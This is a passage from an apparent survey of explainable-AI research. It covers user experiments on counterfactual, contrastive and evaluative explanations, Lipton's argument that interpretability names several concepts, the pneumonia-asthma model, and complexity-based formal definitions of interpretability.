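In the first stage, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the researchers' transformed scale. The improvements with point counterfactuals (about 0.12) and feature importance (about 0.10) were not statistically significant. In the last stage, people with interval counterfactuals also chose the model more often than people without explanations, but only when they could see all the features. Their estimated odds of choosing the model were about 54 times as high as those of otherwise similar people without explanations (a difference of 3.99 on a log-odds scale). Odds can exaggerate differences in percentages, so this doesn't mean that they chose the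 model 54 times as often.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior. A statistically significant improvement of 0.16 and one of 0.12 that narrowly misses significance may well reflect the same underlying effect. It is safer to conclude that interval counterfactuals did better than no explanation.

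The second stage is the best test of whether people had learned how the model worked, and no group was significantly better at predicting its output in that stage. The explanations may have helped people use a prediction in front of them without teaching them anything they could apply to the next house. Relying more on the model was probably sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves. But the experiment didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether people would have relied just as much on a less accurate one.

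### Contrasts for ships' officers

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, instead consulted four experienced marine officers about a system that steers a ship away from collisions. For each possible route, the system adds up costs for things such as collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation and straying from the planned course, then proposes the route with the lowest total. To explain why the system chose one route rather than another, the researchers found the cost on which the chosen route had the greatest advantage and turned it into a sentence about, for example, how close the ship would pass to another vessel.

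Each officer watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. The explanations compared this manoeuvre with the ship's original route and with one alternative. The officers generally rated the explanations useful for understanding the system's reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the explanations contained enough information for their decision, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer ignored them in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough, while another thought they could save time when several ships were involved.

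In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers declined the manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a different one, which would have broken a navigation rule. Explaining the system's costs could not have settled this, because talking to the other ships wasn't among its options. With only four participants and no comparison group, the study is more useful for finding such problems than for measuring benefits. Jose and colleagues leave open whether contrastive explanations help officers decide when to accept a manoeuvre, and warn that the good ratings may partly reflect novelty. Three officers would have preferred to choose the alternative themselves.

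### Contrasts that teach a skill

The clearest evidence for a benefit beyond people's opinions comes from an experiment on learning. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that most explanations are *unilateral*, meaning that they justify the system's choice without considering what the user would have chosen. Gajos and Mamykina had earlier found that people who got recommendations with such explanations did not get better at the task themselves.

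In the new experiment, 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system recommends pilates. A unilateral explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity suits her, it builds strength and flexibility, and she can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

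To find the foil, the researchers trained a second model on people's earlier choices and used it to predict what an average person would pick. A further step found where the two exercises differed, and a language model put the difference into words. There were five groups:

- no help from AI
- a recommendation with a unilateral explanation
- a contrastive explanation with the predicted foil
- a contrastive explanation with a random foil
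- a contrastive explanation after the person had chosen, with that choice as the foil.

People who saw the predicted foil improved their skill at the task significantly more than people who got unilateral explanations, and their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate. They learned about as much as people whose own choice became the foil, but felt more competent, more in control and more connected to the AI. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this difference, because people tend to dislike getting advice after they have decided. Asking users for their foil can therefore make a system less pleasant to use.

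People learned more from predicted foils than from random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. If Miller is right about why foils matter, the difference should be large, since a random foil is unlikely to match what a person was thinking. Part of the benefit may come from seeing two options compared, or from reading a shorter explanation. Using one model of the average person may also have been too crude, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest when they recommend fitting the foil to each individual. They measured only short-term learning.

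People in this experiment learned how to choose exercises, not how the model worked. Users often want that kind of help, but it is useful only if the system is right about exercise. If the system were wrong, an equally clear contrast would teach people its mistakes.

### Miller's proposal to stop defending recommendations

By 2023, Miller had come to think that even contrastive explanations were the wrong basis for helping people make decisions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

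Miller compares existing explainable AI to Bluster. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why the recommended option is better than the foil, but not reasons for thinking that the foil might be right. The explanations for ships' officers fit this description because they mention only costs on which the proposed route does better. The explanation about Natalie is fairer because it mentions that resistance training may build more muscle, but it still justifies the system's choice.

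Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. The system may narrow down the options, but it doesn't necessarily recommend one. The user picks a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. In one imagined example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible conditions as plausible. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then do the same for the other conditions before deciding.

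Several findings led to this proposal. People often accept wrong recommendations (*over-reliance*) or reject correct ones (*under-reliance*). In experiments by Buçinca and others (2021) and by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, apparently because people paid little attention to them. Making people think first, for example by asking for their decision before showing the recommendation, reduced over-reliance slightly, but it didn't significantly improve their performance, and they liked it least. Other studies found that people who did read explanations could become overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

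Miller also draws on research into how experts decide, including Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A single recommendation with reasons in its favour does not help people find such evidence.

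The proposal is meant for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about. Miller accepts that users who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort. The show of hands at the talk doesn't count for much here, because it only measured which of two imaginary friends people preferred, and those who admire Prudence may still want Bluster when they are busy.

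### Testing evidence for and against

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. They measured evidence with a quantity called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature value *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ].

Suppose 80% of expensive houses are in good locations, but only 20% of other houses are. A good location is then four times as likely if the house is expensive, so the weight is log 4. This is positive, so it counts in favour of the hypothesis "expensive". A negative weight counts against the hypothesis, and a weight of zero counts neither for nor against it.

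In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. The researchers scored people's stated probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

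| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People scored significantly better when they saw the evidence on all three prices than with either alternative, and they took no longer. In a separate study, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw all the evidence referred to it more often than the others. They also noticed when two prices had similar support. But the evidence could mislead them. One house had a high price, but all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, so everyone chose medium.

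The gain depends on how often the model is wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on about half of them. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points, but also reduced agreement with right ones by about 7. If these rates held for a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, people would lose more correct answers than they gained. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so we can't tell whether any of the three displays was better than no AI help.

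*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included such a group. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. Some worked alone, and the others saw a recommendation, evidence for and against, or both. People in the evaluative AI group used two buttons to open the evidence, so they could decide when to look at it.

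| Group | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. The differences between the scores were not statistically significant, so they aren't good evidence that the buttons did harm, but they show no benefit either. The group also took significantly longer than people who had no help or only a recommendation. Only 62.6% of its members opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those with any AI help mentioned fewer facts about the individuals than those who had worked alone, which suggests that they relied on the system for some of their reasoning.

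The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz let people skip it. The income task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there was less to explore. The income model was also right for 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool (75%), close to the accuracy at which avoiding recommendations would stop helping in the house experiment. Evaluative AI may therefore be most useful when there are several plausible options and the model is often wrong. Checking factual claims is a possible case, as Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw reasons why a claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false.

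Neither experiment involved experts making important decisions, the situation the proposal was meant for. The same group built a working version of the skin-lesion tool, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), but tested only how accurately its models classified images. The nearest thing to a clinical trial is a case study from a Norwegian hospital, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spent 18 months following the development of a program that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers had tried to explain the model's inner workings, but this did not satisfy the clinicians. They succeeded with a simple graph of the predictions, which let the clinicians compare them with their own assessments.

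This fits Miller's view that experts want to test a judgement rather than hear a defence of it, although the program still gave a prediction. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants. To protect the infants' treatment, the developers showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do, so the study can show that the clinicians came to trust the program but not that it improved their decisions.

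## Zachary Lipton's argument that interpretability is several ideas

Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word "interpretable" covers several different ideas, so calling a model interpretable tells us little until we know which one the speaker means. Researchers might use the word because people understand the model's inner workings, or because a simple graph of its predictions satisfies the people who use it, as at the Norwegian hospital.

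According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Kodratoff called interpretability ill-defined in 1994 and asked researchers in universities and industry to find objective definitions. Zachary Lipton later contributed a detailed argument that the word covers more than one idea.

### From an undefined word to several concepts

The argument has four steps:

1. Papers often call models interpretable without defining the word.
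2. They give different reasons for wanting interpretability.
3. They cite different properties as the ones that make a model interpretable.
4. The word therefore names more than one concept.

The first step leaves open the possibility that everyone agrees on the meaning and nobody has bothered to write it down. The second and third steps are meant to rule this out. The second can't do so alone, because people often want the same thing for different reasons, just as they take the same drug for pain and for fever. The third has a similar weakness, since there may be several ways to achieve one thing. The argument is most convincing when a model has one of the properties and lacks another.

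### Five reasons for wanting an interpretable model

Developers usually score a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels. Someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something this score doesn't measure, and Zachary Lipton finds five such aims in the literature.

*Trust* is the vaguest of these ideas. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results should be enough. But it can also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. That last sense depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it makes mistakes only where people do, handing over control doesn't make the results worse, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, a person should probably keep supervising it.

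*Causality* is the hope that a model will reveal what causes what. A simple model may find a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but it can't rule out some unmeasured factor behind both. At best, interpreting the model suggests hypotheses for scientists to test.

*Transferability* means that a model still works when conditions differ from those in its training data. Using the model can change those conditions. For example, borrowers who know that their credit score depends on their debt ratio can raise the score by asking for higher credit limits without spending more.

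*Informativeness* matters when a person makes the final decision. A program that shows a doctor similar past cases may be useful even if the doctor learns nothing about how it works. Zachary Lipton compares a prediction without reasons to advice from an adviser who tells a student which conference would suit a paper but doesn't say why. The student can't combine that advice with what she already knows.

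The last aim is *fair and ethical decision-making*. An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a program that predicts reoffending discriminates by race. Zachary Lipton argues that people can contest such decisions only if the explanation contains claims that could turn out to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they do.

### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma patients

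To illustrate transferability, Zachary Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the full story. In the mid-1990s, a research project set out to identify high-risk pneumonia patients so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. (The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.)

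The project was also testing a method that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

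The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the data, but they were more worried about problems they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and correct it.

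Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, of 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate graph for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable sacrificed little or no accuracy here. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could remove it by redrawing one graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

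Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said that the uncorrected model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. The example also separates two of the five aims. The graph showed that the model relied on asthma, but people had to use what they knew about hospitals to work out why those patients survived.

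### Three kinds of transparency

Zachary Lipton divides the properties that supposedly make models interpretable into two groups. One, *transparency*, concerns how a model works and comes in three kinds.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take in the whole of it at once, or work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no checks on every path fails the first test but passes the second, because nobody could hold all 1,024 leaves in mind but anyone could follow the ten checks behind a single prediction. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, though Zachary Lipton points out that human limits restrict how much people can disagree about it.

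*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A check such as "blood pressure over 150" has one, but a feature built from a complicated formula does not. Even a familiar feature can have a misleading weight, because the weight depends on what else is in the model. Suppose older people are more likely both to catch flu and to get vaccinated. A model without age as an input might then associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu, while one that includes age might associate it with a lower risk.

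The third kind, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Zachary Lipton noted that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks, even though their training worked very well in practice.

The three-step arthropod classifier easily passes the first two tests. But an entomologist can't learn from reading its steps how the training procedure produced them, or what the procedure would produce from another set of pictures.

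### Explanations after the fact

The second group consists of *post-hoc explanations*, which provide information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. They may be text, pictures, similar examples or an account of what mattered near one input. Anchors and local foil trees belong to this group because both work from a model's outputs.

Zachary Lipton sees an advantage in such explanations, because developers can add them to an opaque model without making it less accurate. But the explanations may be convincing and wrong. In one system, one model played a game and another produced explanations of its strategy. The second model had learned to imitate human players' explanations, so its output could sound sensible without describing what the first model was doing. People also give misleading explanations, as when a college says it rejected applicants for lacking "leadership"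 but the real reason was racial discrimination.

The revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in *Communications of the ACM* adds that research on text and visual explanations lacked a rigorous standard of correctness. Some researchers avoided the problem by asking people which explanations they preferred, which is a poor substitute for such a standard.

### Where the notions conflict

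Human decisions provide the clearest conflict, because they allow post-hoc explanation but have none of the three kinds of transparency. People can usually say why they did something, and others often find the answer useful. But nobody can step through the calculations in a brain, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

In a follow-up, Zachary Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, compares people with linear models and finds that the answers are nearly opposite:

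| Sense of "interpretable" | Linear model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to follow | Yes | No |
| Can explain a decision in words | Perhaps, with a post-hoc method | Yes |
| Can say what in the world the decision depends on | No | Often |

The question of which of the two is more interpretable has no definite answer until we specify the sense of "interpretable". Different senses rank the two in opposite orders, which is better evidence that interpretability is several concepts than the variety of aims is.

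Zachary Lipton also denies that decision trees, rule lists and linear models are intrinsically interpretable, since a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a large tree against a small network, and each check in the tree would still be easy to read. But it does show that a model's type alone does not determine whether it is interpretable. Redundant paths are another reason to doubt that decision trees are intrinsically interpretable.

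Neither linear models nor deep networks are more interpretable in every sense. The training of a linear model is better understood, but the model often needs heavily processed features to match a network's accuracy. The network can use raw inputs that mean something to a person. Choosing between them may therefore mean giving up either decomposability or algorithmic transparency.

One could still argue that interpretability is a single concept with several dimensions, like health. The word "health" has one meaning even though a person can have strong lungs and a weak heart. Zachary Lipton's practical advice would still hold, because a doctor asked about someone's health has to say which part is in trouble.

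### What Zachary Lipton concluded

Lipton concludes in his 2016 paper that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that it had no formal technical meaning at the time. This is a narrower conclusion than the title might suggest, since he doesn't claim that the word is meaningless or that nobody can define it. One of his stated aims is to propose more specific definitions.

Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore choose a definition first. If they mean that the model is transparent, they can show directly that it has this property. For example, a developer could claim that a physician can work through any prediction by hand in two minutes, and somebody else could check that claim. If they mean that the model offers post-hoc explanations, they should state what the explanations are supposed to achieve and provide evidence that they achieve it.

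In the 2017 follow-up, Lipton says more bluntly that interpretable machine learning "admits no clear definition" that could be the foundation of a technical field. But he still asks researchers to decide which definitions matter, and to find out what doctors and other users want before inventing more methods.

### Whether one definition is possible

Saying that a word has no agreed meaning describes how people use it. Saying that no single definition is likely, or that none is possible, is a stronger claim because it also covers definitions that nobody has proposed yet. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that there "cannot be an all-purpose definition", because interpretability depends on the domain.

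Rudin's reason doesn't quite establish this. Whether something is poisonous depends on the animal and the dose, but a single definition of "poisonous" can mention both. A definition of interpretability could likewise mention the user and the task. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) comes close to this by defining interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. But "understandable" is almost as unclear as "interpretable", so people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a given model meets it.

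The more cautious claim, that a single definition is unlikely, is easier to defend. Zachary Lipton's survey gives it some support, but a survey of past usage can't show what researchers will agree on later. Since then, researchers have proposed formal definitions of particular senses of interpretability, as Lipton called for in the 2016 paper.

### Does anyone need the concept?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that we should pay less attention to interpretability in any sense. As Pedeferri (2021) summarizes the argument, the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to put into practice, and people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness. Krishnan concludes that we should pursue those goals directly, because insisting on an interpretable model mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

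This is persuasive when we can measure the goal. A regulator who suspects that a bank's program wrongly refuses more women than men can compare the error rates for the two groups. Reading the program's weights might help find the cause, but the regulator doesn't need to read them to discover the difference, and a program with harmless-looking weights could still have unequal error rates.

Zachary Lipton starts from the same observation, that people want interpretations for the sake of other aims. He suggests replacing some interpretations with better measures of performance, but he explains that this won't always work because people tend to ask for interpretations when they can't express what they want as a number. For example, nobody has a formula for whether a hiring decision is ethical.

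The pneumonia project is a stronger reply. Once the researchers knew about the asthma problem, they could have tested the neural networks for it, but they had no list of other problems to test for. A readable model can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. Krishnan could answer that the model in use need not be the readable one, since a separate set of rules gave the warning. That is fair, but somebody still had to build a readable model, and it would not reveal a fault that only the neural network had.

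Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on medical models, defends a position between the two. Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or to get good decisions from clinicians and models together. This view is consistent with Krishnan's point that interpretability is a means to an end, but keeps it as one option among several. On this view, a less accurate model can also do more good if doctors know when to overrule it.

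Another reply is that understanding is sometimes a goal in itself. A scientist may want to know how a network solves a problem, and someone refused a loan may think the bank owes them its reasons even if the refusal was fair. Krishnan's argument doesn't apply to these cases. It is strongest against people who demand interpretability without saying what they would do with it.

### Whether researchers now agree

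A UK House of Lords committee that took evidence on AI in 2017 found that witnesses used the terms "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in widely varying ways, and sometimes interchangeably. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) quotes this finding and adds that even Doshi-Velez and Kim's common definition was not agreed upon.

More recent evidence suggests partial agreement at best. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 researchers and practitioners who work with language-processing models. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's outputs, whatever happens inside it, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself. Yet seven of the 15 thought the two terms were interchangeable, so at least two people must have given one of these definitions and still considered the terms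 interchangeable. Practitioners used the terms more consistently than academic researchers did. The sample is small, and 80 of the 94 people first contacted did not take up the invitation, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An error rate of around 12% is large compared with 11%, so the share of papers with formal definitions is only approximate. A paper can also state its aim clearly in words without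 defining it formally.

They also surveyed 34 people who had used a total of 40 different methods. Almost a quarter said they had not known which method to choose, and 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. This is roughly what Zachary Lipton predicted in 2017, when he warned that the field had many methods but no agreement on the problems they should solve. But Moshkovitz and colleagues single out counterfactual explanations as a success, because researchers in that area agree on a precise goal, which is to find the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Researchers seem to agree more easily on narrow terms than on "interpretability" itself.

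Other papers from 2026 report the same disagreement over the broad terms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says researchers use them largely interchangeably and offers only provisional definitions for its own use. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers think a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, others think explainable models are automatically interpretable but not the reverse, and the rest treat the words as synonyms. Zhong's review was not meant to be systematic or exhaustive, so it can't show how common each position is.

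The new definitions also conflict with each other. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can reach a meaningful understanding, so it depends on the observer. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines it mainly by the model's form, independent of anyone's knowledge of the subject. The three-step arthropod classifier could be more interpretable to an entomologist than to someone who has never heard of compound eyes under Zhong's definition, but it would be equally interpretable to both under the physics paper's. The physics paper also counts whether the developers have released the code, so releasing a network's code could make it more interpretable without making its calculations easier to follow.

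## Formal definitions of interpretability and what they capture

Zhong's definition and the one in the physics paper are both in words, so people can disagree about whether a particular model meets them. Other researchers have written mathematical definitions and can prove which models satisfy them. One family of these definitions ranks models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their predictions. Another counts a model as interpretable to anyone who could predict its output. These exact definitions make it easier to test Rudin's claim that no definition can serve every purpose.

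### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers. The editor might tell a rejected author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor might say that the system rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point, or that it accepts only 1 in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal.

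Each reply answers a different question about the classifier. Barceló and colleagues state these questions for models whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1, and add one about checking an answer:

- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most *k* features change the prediction?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: do some *k* or fewer of the instance's feature values guarantee the prediction?
- *Checking a sufficient reason*: does this particular set of values guarantee the prediction?
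- *Counting completions*: given values for some features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to the output 1?

They then compare whole classes of model, such as decision trees and neural networks. For a given question, one class is strictly *more c-interpretable* than another if the question belongs to an easier *complexity class* for the first than for the second. Complexity classes group problems by how quickly the work grows as the input, which here includes the model itself, gets larger. Five of them matter here:

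- *PTIME*: the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists usually count such problems as manageable.
- *NP*: a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". If someone names two changes that supposedly reverse a prediction, running the model once settles the matter, but finding them may mean searching a huge number of combinations.
- *coNP*: a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no". One counterexample proves that a set of features doesn't guarantee a prediction.
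- *Σ₂ᵖ*: even a proposed answer is hard to check. Someone who names ten features as a sufficient reason must still rule out every counterexample.
- *#P*: the task is to count all the solutions instead of finding one.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. The comparisons assume that the classes differ in difficulty, as most computer scientists believe.

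### Trees and perceptrons swap places

Barceló and colleagues applied the definition to three kinds of model. A *free binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin. No path through it tests the same feature twice. A *perceptron* gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network with several layers of such sums.

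| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams are easier than neural networks on every question, and perceptrons are easier than neural networks on all but counting. This fits the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Perceptrons are easier than diagrams for finding the smallest sufficient reason but harder for counting, so neither is easier overall.

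For example, suppose a bank's perceptron gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 2 for a long credit history, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four has 12 points. To find the smallest change that leads to refusal, we remove the largest weights first. Without the job the applicant still has 7 points, and without the job and the savings only 4, so two changes are needed. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep the largest weights first. The job alone guarantees only 5 points, but the job and the savings guarantee 8, which is enough for approval.

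Counting has no such shortcut, because many small weights can also add up to the threshold. In this example, the model approves 8 of the 16 possible applicants: seven who have a job and at least one other feature, and one who has everything except a job. With a hundred features and irregular weights with many digits, an exact count may take too much computation.

It is easy to count the inputs for which a decision tree makes a given prediction. The book-reading tree has four binary features and so 16 possible inputs. The path for a short text in a new thread covers a quarter of them, and the path for a short follow-up by a known author covers an eighth, so the tree predicts Read for three-eighths of all inputs. But the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find, because a tree has no weights to rank and how much a feature matters depends on the values of the others.

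The tie between perceptrons and networks on counting is only partial. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly approximate the count for a perceptron, or find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, it can do neither quickly for networks.

The table also doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since a few layers are enough to make every question hard. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory that treats the number of changes as a small quantity separate from the size of the network. They proved that networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than networks with 36 for the minimum-change question. The proof requires a further assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the precision of the weights. It doesn't show that each extra layer makes a network harder to explain.

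### Later results on familiar models

Much of the later work concerns models that people already had opinions about. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies *ensembles*, in which several models vote on the prediction. On all four questions, an ensemble of decision trees is in the same complexity class as a neural network. Using smaller trees doesn't help, but using only a few trees makes several kinds of explanation manageable again. With linear models, however, an ensemble of just two is already hard to explain. An intuitive reason is that two thresholds can together require a total to equal an exact number, and finding weights that add up to an exact number is a classic hard problem.

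To a person, though, two short lists of weights don't seem much harder to read than one. Bassan and colleagues call what they measure *computational interpretability* and accept that it differs from human understanding.

The gap is wider for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, much like the graphs in the pneumonia model. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of computing an explanation depends on what values the features can take. If each feature has a short list of possible values, a computer can quickly find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason by trying all the values one feature at a time. With continuous features, finding either is still quick if the functions are smooth curves, but hard if each function is a small neural network. A doctor looking at the graph for age would see much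 the same line in each case.

Questions about a whole model can be easier to answer than questions about one prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves this for probabilistic sufficient reasons, which only have to preserve the prediction most of the time. For a single prediction, the deletion procedure can fail because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability of keeping the prediction, as in the earlier three-feature example. Averaged over all eight inputs in that example, this probability is 0.531 with no features fixed, 0.563 with one, 0.625 with two and 1 with all three. The average can never fall as we fix more features, so the deletion procedure works for the whole model.

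For decision trees, a computer can quickly find a minimal set of features that is enough, on average across inputs, to explain the predictions, although the same task for one prediction is NP-hard. The result extends to neural networks if the inputs come from a fixed set of data. An explanation of this kind helps a developer who wants to know which features a model relies on, but it is much less useful to an author who wants to know why their paper was rejected.

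### Which questions should count

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive. They note that their rankings depend on the questions they chose and measure the worst case, which can be misleading. Tree ensembles rank as poorly as neural networks, yet Ignatiev and colleagues' solver typically listed every explanation for such ensembles in seconds. A decision tree with a million leaves belongs to a class that ranks as easy, even though nobody could read it.

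In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023) tried to make the choice of questions less arbitrary. They hold that no single kind of explanation is always best, so they designed a logical language in which people can write their own questions about a decision tree. People can also combine questions, for example to ask whether two inputs share a smallest sufficient reason. An entomologist could use a similar language to ask what a group of pictures labelled Spider have in common.

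An earlier language by some of the same researchers could not express the smallest sufficient reason, but some questions it could express about decision trees were harder to answer than any of the yes-or-no questions in Barceló's table. The new language restricts what people can ask so that a solver can answer with a manageable number of searches. An implementation of part of the language answered, in seconds, questions about trees with thousands of nodes. It showed that, for one tree that recognised handwritten digits, adding a single white pixel could change the label of a 3, while reversing every pixel of an 8 left its label unchanged.

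A common language improves on four hand-picked questions, but the results still depend on which language is chosen. Decision trees look hopeless in the first language and manageable in the second.

Barceló's table leaves out the obvious question of what a model will output for a given input. A computer can answer it quickly for all three kinds of model by running them, so all three would rank equally on this question. Yet being able to work out a model's output is roughly what Zachary Lipton calls simulatability, and other researchers have built a definition of interpretability around it.

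### Predicting the output yourself

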